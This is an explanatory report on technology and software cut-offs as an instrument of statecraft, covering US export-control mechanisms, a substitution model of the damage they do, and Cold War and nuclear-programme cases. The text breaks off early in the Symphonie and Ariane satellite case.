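# Technology and Software Cut-offs as a Tool of Statecraft: Historical Cases and Their Effects

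## What is a technology cut-off, and how is one imposed?

A technology cut-off is a government's withdrawal or refusal of access to a technology, which may be a machine, a component, know-how, a program or an online service. The term also covers a supplier that stops serving a customer under its government's orders or pressure. The state that imposes or threatens the cut-off is the sender, and the state, firm or institution that stands to lose access is the target. The modern practice dates from the start of the Cold War. In 1949 the United States adopted its first comprehensive peacetime export controls and set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee through which it and its allies controlled technology exports to communist states until 1994. For decades export control was a subject for specialists, and Levine (2024) notes in *Controlling for the Future* that news articles of the early 2020s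 looked back on it as a former "backwater". It drew wider attention when the United States used the controls against large Chinese technology firms and then, in 2022, against Russia.

### Denial, coercion and dangerous products

Denial keeps the target weaker, whatever the target does. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling described export controls in these terms in 1958. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* quotes his view that export controls should reduce another country's military strength by enough to justify the harm to the country that imposes them, including any loss of its own strength.

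Coercion uses the loss of access, or the threat of it, to make the target change a policy. The historian Tor Egil Førland argued in 1991 that sanctions coerce, whereas CoCom was economic warfare because it existed to impede Soviet military capabilities. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, a literature survey by Kline and Hwang (2021), summarises his argument. The distinction changes how success is judged. A coercing government has to be willing to restore access once the target complies, or the target has no reason to comply. A government pursuing denial isn't offering to restore access, so it can succeed without any concession from the target. Coercion can fail even when it causes severe economic harm.

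A government may also withdraw a product because it thinks the product itself is too dangerous to leave in foreign hands. In June 2026, the United States issued an order against two of Anthropic's AI models that applied to customers in every country at once. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the order was based on this risk of diversion.

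Measures often mix these purposes. According to Levine, the American controls that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine restricted technology to limit Russia's capacity to project power, and luxury goods to discourage support for the Russian government. The published reasons for the 2022 controls on chips for China concern weapons and surveillance, but officials also spoke of economic goals and strategic competition. A measure can achieve one aim and miss the others, so anyone assessing it has to specify which aim they are judging it against.

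### What a government can withdraw, and how soon it hurts

Losing access to know-how takes the longest to show its effects. A country that can no longer obtain foreign designs, training or manufacturing methods keeps its existing plants running, and the gap appears in the next generation of products, perhaps years later. According to Kline and Hwang, in 1976 a Pentagon panel under J. Fred Bucy nevertheless called control of design and manufacturing know-how "absolutely vital" to American superiority, and wanted to control revolutionary technologies more than individual products.

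A ban on sales of finished goods, such as factory machines, hurts only when the owner wants to expand or replace equipment, because the machines already installed keep working. A ban on spare parts hurts sooner, because every machine wears. The owner can use stockpiled parts and strip others from idle machines for a while, and how long these last depends on how heavily the machines are used.

The effect of a software cut-off depends heavily on the form of the licence. A program bought outright runs indefinitely, while a subscription may stop at the next renewal or the next check with the supplier's server. If only updates are cut off, the program still runs, but security holes stay open and it gradually becomes less compatible with newer systems. American officials have softened their own measures because of these risks. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, notes that they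 let American users of the banned Russian security firm Kaspersky receive updates for a time, and licensed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to keep existing networks running.

A supplier can cut off hosted services, such as e-mail, cloud storage or an AI model run on its own computers, within minutes. The customer has no working copy and may also lose access to its own data if it is stored under the same account. European politicians use the term "kill switch" for a foreign government's power to have such a service disabled. The owner of a satellite system can stop its signals just as quickly, or make them less accurate without switching them off. The United States deliberately degraded the civil signal of its GPS navigation satellites until 2000, and in 2007, according to Chavez, it committed to building future satellites without that capability.

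### The American legal routes

The United States has an unusually elaborate system for imposing cut-offs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most of it. BIS controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations.

A cut-off first requires jurisdiction over the item. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers all items inside the United States, all items of American origin wherever they are, and foreign-made goods whose controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value. That share is usually 25 per cent, but it is 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries and zero for certain sensitive items. Most published software and research falls outside the rules, so a government can do little to recall a program that anyone may already download.

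Exporting an item within this jurisdiction requires permission only if a **licence requirement** applies, which may depend on the item, the destination, the use or the user. An export licence is the government's permission to supply a controlled item, technology or service to a foreign party. A licence requirement is formally milder than a ban, but BIS can turn it into one by announcing that it will presume denial, as it did in October 2022 for chipmaking equipment bound for certain Chinese users. Holding a licence offers little security, since the government may revoke it without notice.

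An **Entity List** entry applies the licence requirement to a named foreign party. Under the regulations, BIS may list parties "reasonably believed" to be involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or to pose a significant risk of becoming involved. No conviction or proven breach is needed. Each entry states which items need a licence, and the usual exceptions do not apply unless the entry preserves them. BIS's *Entity List* page dates the first edition to February 1997, when the concern was diversion to weapons of mass destruction; the grounds have since widened considerably. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended that change in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

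The **foreign direct product rule** carries American controls to certain goods made abroad. Take a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan. The chip falls under American jurisdiction if two conditions hold:

1. It is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or it comes from a plant that is itself such a product, or whose essential equipment is.
2. It is going to a destination, use or customer within the scope of the particular version of the rule.

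The company must then check whether that transaction needs a licence. Before 2020, Levine writes, the government had used the rule mainly for rocket and missile technology and other specialised security concerns. It then applied the rule to chips bound for Huawei and, in 2022, to goods bound for Russia and Belarus. The United States makes few of the world's advanced chips, but it supplies technology behind many of the tools used to make them, so a rule covering those tools let it restrict sales of chips made abroad.

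An export can take place entirely inside the United States. Under the **deemed-export** rule, showing or explaining controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS excludes object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A foreign engineer who reads a controlled program's source code in a California office has therefore received a deemed export, but just running the compiled program would not count as one.

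Export control law developed around shipments of goods and disclosures of technical information, so it fits hosted services awkwardly, because the customer receives neither. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this by controlling the supply of hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide computing power, above a set threshold, to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent Chinese and other restricted customers from getting around the limits on physical shipments by renting the same chips in third countries.

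BIS can also bypass its public lists and write privately to a single firm. Its "is informed" letter tells the recipient that particular items, customers or activities now need a licence. BIS (2024) warns exporters that ignoring such a letter carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as any other breach. The letters can cover items that were free of controls the day before, and Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that BIS may send them ahead of a formal change of policy. The attraction of this method is its speed. For several categories of weapons-related use, eCFR's *Control Policy* text allows officials to give notice orally and follow with a written version within two working days, and goods already in transit may go no further without a licence. However, the requirement binds only the recipient, so a competitor that has had no letter may be free to keep selling the same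 item.

The Treasury imposes **financial sanctions**, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once the president has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the Treasury can forbid Americans to deal with a named person or organisation. The ban covers ordinary commercial services, whether or not the technology is sensitive, which is how sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court came to threaten his e-mail. Proposing a measure can be enough to frighten a target. In February 2026 the Treasury proposed to bar the Swiss bank MBaer from the American financial system, and Chavez reports that the bank went into liquidation the next day, although the Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already appealing against a Swiss order revoking its licence, so the American proposal may only have hastened its closure.

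A government can press a company to cut off a customer without ordering it to. Rudolph (2025), a former White House budget official, points out in *A 'Kill Switch' Could Shutter Europe's Access to US Tech. Here's How* that an administration could threaten the federal contracts of technology companies that keep serving a disfavoured customer. A company can also choose to cut or limit service itself, as SpaceX did when it restricted Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet without an American order. The effect on the customer may be the same as that of a government order, but a contract can restrain a supplier's discretion, while it cannot override an order.

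### Weaponized interdependence

Legal powers of this kind would matter little if customers could easily do without American firms. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, argue that they often cannot because global networks tend to grow unevenly, leaving a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. Many of those hubs lie within the jurisdiction of the United States or a few other states. A state that controls a hub, and has domestic institutions capable of directing it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or deny adversaries access (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman tested the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments, and found that American power varied with jurisdiction and institutions as they expected. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*,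 describes the idea more generally as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over the others in it. The theory explains where the leverage comes from but not how much a target loses when it is used, which depends on the target's alternatives.

### Why substitution decides the damage

A standard formula from production theory shows how much turns on substitution. Suppose a firm or an industry loses part of one input while everything else stays the same. Its output, relative to output before the cut-off, is

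[(1 − a) + a·q^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Here *a* is the input's share of costs before the cut-off, *q* is the fraction of the input still available, and *s* is how easily other inputs can replace it. When *s* is close to zero, the producer needs its inputs in nearly fixed proportions, as an aircraft maker needs a set number of engines for each plane.

In this example, the input accounts for 5 per cent of costs and half of its supply disappears. If *s* = 0.2, the inner exponent is −4, and 0.5 to the power −4 is 16, so the bracket becomes 0.95 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.75. Raising that to the outer exponent, −0.25, gives about 0.87, so output falls by about 13 per cent. At *s* = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but its limit is *q* to the power *a*, and output falls by only 3.4 per cent. The table also includes a harsher cut-off that leaves a tenth of the supply.

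| Input still available | Fall in output, s = 0.2 | Fall in output, s = 1 | Fall in output, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 13% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| One tenth | 79% | 11% | 5.8% |

The input is equally cheap in every column, so its price and its share of trade are poor guides to the danger of losing it. At *s* = 3, even a complete loss reduces output by only 7.4 per cent, but at *s* = 1 or below it stops production entirely. A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few providers that customers cannot quickly replace the ones they lose, which means both *s* and *q* are low.

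Førland reached a similar view from the history of the embargo. In a 1993 article that Kline and Hwang quote, he identified the top strategic item as the one "relatively most expensive for the importing country to produce domestically". He had earlier agreed with President Eisenhower that no goods are strategic by nature. An ordinary component with one foreign maker may be more useful for a sender to withhold than an impressive weapon part with five. Kline and Hwang infer that a country acting alone achieves nothing if the target can easily buy the same technology elsewhere.

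The formula describes a single moment and omits several things that matter in real cases. Stockpiles postpone the loss, sometimes until the dispute is over, and smuggling can keep *q* well above what the sender intended. Substitution gets easier as engineers redesign products and buyers find new suppliers, so a calculation with *s* = 0.2 may suit the first six months but badly overstate the loss in the fifth year. New research can even create a domestic industry that would not otherwise have existed. The formula can also understate the harm. It measures quantity but not quality, so a firm that replaces every lost chip with a slower one may show no shortage, and it leaves out the harm to other firms that may depend on the producer's output.

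### What would have happened anyway?

Measuring the effect of a cut-off requires comparing what happened to the target with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the cut-off, which nobody can observe. The political scientists McCormack and Pascoe, whose 2017 article Kline and Hwang summarise, urge scholars and policymakers to ask how the target of sanctions would have behaved if the sender had never imposed them. The question matters just as much for coercion, because a government that gives way may have been about to change course for its own reasons.

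Comparing a target before and after a cut-off seldom isolates the cut-off's effect. Senders tend to choose firms that are growing fast or states already in crisis, whose paths would have been unusual anyway. Targets that expect a cut-off stock up beforehand, which inflates the "before" figure and makes the later drop look worse. Cut-offs also tend to coincide with tariffs, wars or other sanctions.

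A technology gap can be weak evidence that an embargo worked. In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet chip industry trailed the American industry by eight to nine years. But Merton reports that the agency judged export controls only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management.

When a cut-off hits some firms but not others, researchers can better estimate its effect with difference-in-differences, which compares how the two groups changed over the same period. Suppose the sales of listed firms fall by 10 per cent while those of similar unlisted firms fall by 4 per cent. The estimated effect is a fall of six percentage points. This estimate assumes that both groups' sales would otherwise have changed at the same rate, and that the cut-off did not affect the unlisted firms. The second assumption is often doubtful. The estimate is too high if unlisted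 firms picked up their rivals' lost orders, and too low if they lost sales because foreign suppliers grew wary of the whole country.

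## Did the Cold War embargo hold back Soviet technology?

Researchers cannot run a difference-in-differences study of the Cold War embargo, because CoCom's controls covered the whole Soviet bloc at once and left no similar Soviet industry uncontrolled for comparison. They rely instead on official estimates, mostly by people who ran the controls or spied on the bloc, and on the judgement of economists and historians. Nearly all agree that Soviet technology lagged behind, but they do not agree on how much of the lag the embargo caused.

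### How CoCom worked

CoCom met in Paris and had no founding treaty. Its members were Japan and the NATO countries except Iceland, joined by Australia in 1989. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the arrangement as a "gentlemen's agreement", kept informal out of deference to governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. The members negotiated three common lists of embargoed goods, covering munitions, atomic energy, and dual-use industrial goods such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. Each government then licensed its own exporters. Decisions had to be unanimous but were not binding, according to a CIA paper on the committee.

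Decisions had to be unanimous, so every member could veto exports, and the United States did so most often, as Marks (2023) notes in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. The other members resented this. When the lists were revised in 1959, the United States wanted members to consult one another before exporting three items of electronic equipment. The others refused because they expected the Americans to object to most requests. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the committee put off the new list for a month, which the United States spent lobbying individual members.

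A government could ask for an exception to sell a listed item by arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of their ballistic missiles. Members also interpreted the same technical limits differently. In doubtful cases, American firms tended to refuse the order or apply for approval, while foreign firms were more likely to ship the goods, according to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*.

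### From products to know-how

In 1976, a Pentagon panel under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, tried to make the controls more rational. It studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) argues that the buyer of a finished product usually learns little about current design or manufacturing, but that a Western company that builds a complete factory and trains its staff hands over nearly everything, and no government can take that knowledge back.

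The panel therefore wanted officials to concentrate on detailed design and manufacturing instructions, products that came with sophisticated operating or maintenance know-how, and "keystone" equipment. A keystone machine is the one specialised tool that completes a production line whose other machines are general-purpose. The panel wanted products without direct military significance taken off the lists. It put no trust in buyers' promises about how they would use know-how or manufacturing equipment.

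This should have shortened the lists, but they grew. The Defense Department built on the panel's work with a list of militarily critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking. Because manufacturing knowledge serves both civilian and military production, controls on it have no obvious limit. Bucy's panel argued for controls even on computers in commercial use, because familiarity with them would increase Soviet "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

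Foreign policy and domestic politics both favoured tighter controls. Lind and Mastanduno describe how Presidents Carter and Reagan tightened them in response to the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Members of Congress publicised cases such as the trucks that carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan, which came from a plant on the Kama River full of Western machinery. Officials might have to answer later for removing an item from the control list, but they risked little by keeping it there. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

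A National Academies panel asked the Pentagon to explain the military significance of such low-level goods and received no information. In *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* (1987), it called Bucy's criteria theoretically sound but not always useful in practice. The panel then tried to write better criteria but abandoned the attempt.

Soviet practice also cast doubt on Bucy's relaxed view of product sales. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a report from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, concluded that most Soviet requests for technology were for hardware alone, which engineers took apart and copied. The Soviet copy of Intel's 8080A processor kept most of the part number. The report therefore judged it as important to protect dual-use products as the know-how behind them.

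### What the estimates measure

The economist Philip Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay Soviet progress. Lind and Mastanduno call his study authoritative, but his conclusion is a judgement, and he did not estimate the length of the delay. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He did not say how much of that lead was due to the controls. Mountain had also sat on Bucy's panel, so he was judging a policy he had helped to design and run.

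Other officials measured the gap very differently.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | American lead in electronics | 2–5 years |
| William Casey, CIA director, 1984 | Soviet lag in microelectronics | about 5 years, down from 10 in the mid-1970s |
| Defense Department, mid-1980s | American lead in microelectronics | 4–6 years, down from 10–12 in the mid-1970s |
| CIA, 1986 | Soviet lag in the chip industry | 8–9 years |

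Casey's figures appear in the CIA's *Technology for Peace* (1984), and Lind and Mastanduno report the Defense Department's. Mountain's estimate of the lead is at most half of what Casey and the Pentagon thought the lead had been only a few years earlier. The CIA's estimate rose from five years in 1984 to eight or nine in 1986, although Casey was describing the technology and the later analysts were describing the industry. These estimates differ too much for anyone to have worked out from them how much of the gap the embargo caused.

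According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* (1987), Pentagon studies also estimated that free access to the forbidden technology would save the Soviet armed forces $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that matching the Soviet gain would cost the United States $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion in extra defence spending. Both ends of the second range are exactly 14.6 times those of the first, so the second estimate seems to be a conversion of the first and adds no evidence.

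Better evidence on the embargo came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, who gave French intelligence thousands of pages on how Moscow collected Western technology. The Military Industrial Commission gathered requests from weapons designers in twelve industries, budgeted for them and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and the agencies met about a third of them in full or in part. The American officials who published these figures in 1985 saw them as a strong sign that export controls, counter-intelligence and company security were having some effect.

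This is the most direct evidence that the West denied the Soviet military things it wanted. It doesn't isolate the embargo's effect, since a request could also fail because a company had good security. Many requests also succeeded for reasons unrelated to lax export licensing. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had supplied some 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The National Academies panel pointed out that export controls are not a means of stopping spies. About 90 per cent of the documents Moscow collected were unclassified.

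The Soviets estimated that documents they obtained on the American F-18 fighter saved their radar and aviation industries about five years of development.

### Could the Soviet system use what it got?

The main rival explanation for the gap is that the Soviet economy used technology poorly, regardless of how it obtained it. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a study for the Hoover Institution, attribute the gap mostly to this. They note that it did not close between 1969, when the United States relaxed its controls, and 1979, when it tightened them. They found no substantial evidence that American policy had much effect.

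They argue that a computer centre in 1985 needed hardware and software engineers, data analysts and technical managers, as well as schools and suppliers to support them, and that an imported machine brought none of these. Soviet research institutes guarded their results, and new processes put factory managers' output quotas at risk. Engineers who copied a Western product started from a design that was already dated, and by the time they had equipped a plant to make it, the West had newer ones.

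Hanson found that Soviet chemical plants stayed dependent on foreign help after importing foreign equipment. One group of managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. Years after Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, a 1975 survey cited by Merton found that 85 per cent of Soviet design offices were still copying designs by hand on tracing paper. Many of the photocopiers stood unused.

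But the before-and-after comparison is weaker than it looks. If Casey and the Pentagon were right, the gap in microelectronics roughly halved between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, when CoCom granted thousands of exceptions and the Soviets stole technology on a large scale. Casey said that Zelenograd, the Soviet counterpart to Silicon Valley, had been built from scratch with Western equipment. Soviet industry could apparently use foreign technology in the field that worried Washington most. If so, withholding it could have slowed the Soviets down. The 1986 CIA estimate, however, casts some doubt on how far they caught up.

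The Soviet Union also absorbed technology worst in the sectors where the embargo mattered least. The military had first call on money, equipment and talented people, and the National Academies panel judged that it had used them effectively to meet its objectives. Idle photocopiers in a factory are therefore weak evidence of how well a missile design bureau used technology. Both explanations can be true, with the economic system accounting for the general backwardness and the embargo adding some delay and expense to weapons development.

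Marks goes much further and says export controls played a critical role in winning the Cold War. His main illustration is that visitors to Russia after 1989 found a society resembling America in the early 1950s. Central planning would explain that at least as well, and Marks himself says that the Soviet bloc had chosen to isolate itself from Western trade. Merton makes a better argument for the controls' effect by pointing out that Moscow lobbied hard against them. Governments seldom fight something that does them no harm, though we can't infer from the lobbying how much harm the controls did.

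### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most notorious breach of the embargo took place in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, and the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines worth about $17 million. A shipyard in Leningrad used them to make submarine propellers. A machine that can cut a large blade to a precise, smooth curve makes a propeller quieter, because fewer bubbles form and collapse along the blades.

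Toshiba had turned the Soviets down before. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered after learning that French firms were already selling them similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. The French government's excuse was that the French machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

The affair became public in 1987. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers on the Capitol steps, and in 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from the American market for three years. For the same period, it barred both companies and the Toshiba parent company from federal contracts.

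Lind and Mastanduno write that NATO's sensors could no longer track submarines fitted with the new propellers. Marks reports an estimate that new tracking equipment might cost the Pentagon as much as $8 billion. Some in Congress cited a figure of $30 billion, but Merton traces it to an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet.

It is much less certain that the sale was decisive. Propellers are only one source of a submarine's noise, along with its pumps, turbines and gears, and the Soviets were working on quieter boats before the machines arrived. They knew how easily their submarines could be heard, because the American navy spy John Walker had been selling them secrets since the late 1960s. The 1985 Pentagon paper lists a Western acoustic spectrum analyser, which Soviet military intelligence obtained, among the acquisitions that helped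 with quieting. The French machines make the effect of the sale even harder to judge. Toshiba and Kongsberg probably sped up an improvement that was already under way, but the public estimates don't establish by how much.

The case nevertheless counts in the embargo's favour. If a few machine tools really made Soviet submarines harder to find, then the embargo had kept them noisier until those tools were sold, and its effect had been as large as the harm done by the breach.

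### The Siberian gas pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, with European companies supplying much of the equipment. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan held Moscow responsible and barred American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. The ban also affected European manufacturers, which had built their turbines around General Electric parts and designs. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence, including for contracts they had already signed.

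The historians Krige and Daniels describe the dispute that followed as the low point in CoCom's history (*Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). British, French and West German firms had to break either an American order or a Soviet contract, and their governments told them to deliver. Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally, complained that people in Britain were losing jobs because of the policy and said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister called the policy economic warfare against America's own allies. When firms shipped equipment, Washington punished several of them by cutting off their access to American goods and technology, but the deliveries continued.

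Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, saying that the allies had agreed to work towards a common policy on trade with the East. Martial law in Poland continued until July 1983. The Soviets finished the pipeline, which was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984. Lind and Mastanduno quote a judgement that the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

The sanctions failed to coerce the Soviet Union over Poland and did very little to deny it technology. The United States had leverage over the turbines, but could use it only through companies whose own governments wanted the pipeline built. Its legal claim over these foreign firms became much weaker when those governments ordered them to ignore it.

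### Did sabotaged software blow up a pipeline?

According to a popular story, the United States also sabotaged the Soviet gas network. Thomas Reed, who had worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, told it in his 2004 memoir *At the Abyss*. He wrote that the CIA knew from Vetrov's documents what the Soviets wanted to steal, and let them acquire pipeline-control software with a hidden flaw. By his account, the software ran normally for a time, then raised the pressure beyond what the pipe's joints and welds could bear, causing a huge explosion in Siberia in the summer of 1982.

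Gus Weiss, a White House official who had been on Bucy's panel and was involved in the deception programme, supported part of this account in a 1996 essay. In the essay, which a website later reposted as *The Farewell Dossier* (2008), he wrote that flawed turbines had ended up on a Soviet gas pipeline and faulty chips in military equipment. He did not mention an explosion.

Reed's account is the only evidence for the explosion. No Soviet document, satellite picture or press report from 1982 is known to confirm it. A retired KGB officer from the region denied the story in 2004, though he had his own reasons to. He said the only pipeline blast he knew of in 1982 was a small one caused by bad construction. The political scientist Thomas Rid reviewed the evidence in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) and found it too thin to prove the case. The pipeline Reagan had tried to stop was still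 under construction, so it can't have been the one said to have exploded. The deception programme probably existed, but the explosion is unproven and doesn't belong in an assessment of the embargo.

### Is China a different kind of target?

Lind and Mastanduno think that today's controls on chips for China are less likely to succeed than CoCom's controls were. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Several of the countries whose help Washington needs also feel less threatened by China than they did by the Soviet Union. Above all, Chinese firms compete on world markets and have proved good at absorbing foreign technology, as with solar panels and batteries.

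Levin and colleagues accept that China does this better than the Soviet Union did, but say it still has some of the same organisational problems. State-owned and mixed-ownership companies still accounted for 67.6 per cent of Chinese business spending on research and development in 2019. Universities carried out only about 7.4 per cent of all Chinese research and development in 2018, and their links with industry were weak. Levin and colleagues suggest that such differences may do more than any export restriction to preserve the American lead.

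Their reply dates from April 2023, and Chinese progress in chips and AI models since then has made it harder to sustain. It is also an odd defence of export controls, because if China can't make good use of foreign technology, it loses little when the United States withholds it. A country that absorbs technology well has more to lose from a cut-off, at least at first, but the same ability helps it find substitutes later. The Soviet Union was poor at both absorbing technology and finding substitutes, so its experience gives little guidance on how long a cut-off would hurt a more capable country.

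## Do countries refused a technology learn to make it themselves?

Soviet industry coped badly with the embargo, but other targets have built technology that other countries withheld. In an essay for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think-tank, Arindam Goswami describes a "boomerang effect", in which a refusal eventually produces a stronger competitor. His examples include China, which tested an atomic bomb four years after Soviet help ended, and India, which learned to launch satellites cheaply after an international agreement restricted its access to rocket technology.

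These events happened, but they support the claim only if the country would otherwise have built the technology later or not at all. A fair test also has to count the countries that were refused a technology and failed to make it.

### Britain after the McMahon Act

British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In August 1946 Congress ended this cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act. The United States wanted to keep its monopoly on the bomb. The Act made passing restricted atomic information to any other country, including an ally, a crime punishable by death in the most serious cases.

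Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. A UK Government chronology describes this as a decision to "resume" an independent programme, because Britain had begun its own work before joining the American project. The government had also announced an atomic research establishment in October 1945, months before the McMahon Act. National pride also mattered. History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2022) quotes an official who recalled the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, saying, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Given that view, Bevin might well have wanted a British bomb even if the Americans had kept sharing.

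Britain tested its bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952, six years after the Act. Between 1946 and 1952, the programme took about 11 per cent of the budget of the Ministry of Supply, which equipped the armed forces, according to the UK Defence Journal. Semple and Sullivan, in *The Bomb*, note that the device resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki and that several of its builders had worked on the Manhattan Project. These scientists could still use what they already knew after Congress cut off new information. The cut-off may also have been less complete than the law suggests. Automatic Ballpoint's blog essay *Underground Testing* (2010) argues that the two countries quietly kept cooperating on atomic weapons throughout the period.

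The 1952 test did not win back American cooperation, because the United States was already moving on to the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957 and 1958, Congress amended the Act, and the two governments signed a new nuclear agreement in 1958. Britain had used its proven ability to build the weapons alone to regain American cooperation.

### China after the Soviet experts left

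China's first nuclear bomb is the most famous example of a technology that a country made itself after being refused help. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) gives the usual account, in which the Sino-Soviet split left China to pursue nuclear weapons "in the spirit of self-reliance". Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, use Chinese and Russian archives to show how much help the Soviets had given China beforehand.

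China and the Soviet Union signed six agreements between 1954 and 1958, covering almost every step from uranium prospecting to a test explosion. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor, a cyclotron for nuclear physics and sample missiles. Between 1955 and 1959 it sent 233 experts to help design and build China's nuclear industry, and about 260 Chinese received training in nuclear engineering. But Moscow let its lecturers explain only a bomb design from 1951, and it turned down a proposal to share a more advanced one.

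Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev gave this help because he needed Mao's support against rivals at home. By 1958 he was secure, and Mao had begun to alarm him. China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. It also delayed giving the Soviets a captured American missile, which arrived without its heat-seeking sensor. In June 1959 the Soviets told Beijing that they were withholding a promised teaching model of an atomic bomb, which had been sitting in guarded railway cars for months. By late August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home, taking important blueprints with them.

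The withdrawal damaged China's nuclear program. Only nine of the 30 nuclear projects that the Soviets had promised to help build were complete by September 1960. Another nine shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials, and Chinese engineers often had to start over. In July 1959, Premier Zhou Enlai had relayed a plan to develop the bomb in eight years. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years later.

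Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964, ahead of plan, without the earlier Soviet aid, and that the withdrawal of aid may have delayed the test. Mao had told his generals in June 1958, while the aid was still flowing, that China could make atomic and hydrogen bombs within ten years. The refusal angered Chinese leaders, who code-named the bomb project "596" after the month of the Soviet letter. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, writes that the name was meant to strengthen the scientists' resolve. A Soviet diplomat called the decision to withhold the teaching model a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the bomb and left Moscow without leverage.

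China's hydrogen bomb is better evidence for self-reliance, because the Soviets had not shared that technology. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Liu Jie, a senior official in the nuclear ministry, realised they never would and decided that theoretical work could not wait for the first atomic test. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, only 32 months after its first atomic explosion. Expecting a refusal seems to have led China to start the work sooner, although the work still relied on an industry the Soviets had helped to create.

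Nobody outside China knew what the bomb programme cost. Barnett (1966), in *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?*, listed the facilities it needed, priced them at American rates and arrived at $2.5 billion for 1957 to 1964. Other estimates he collected ranged from about $250 million to, on one reading, $6.8 billion. For comparison, he calculated that 38 new fertiliser plants, costing $2.4 billion, would have met the lowest estimate of China's fertiliser needs. Zhao writes that the government kept funding the nuclear programme lavishly during the Great Leap Forward, when at least 30 million people starved to death.

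### Symphonie and Ariane

In the early 1970s France and West Germany had a communications satellite, Symphonie, but no European rocket able to launch it, so they asked NASA. The United States was wary of helping competitors to Intelsat, the American-led organisation that ran international satellite communications, and agreed to launch Symphonie only if it was not used commercially. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* records that the two Symphonie satellites went up from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975.

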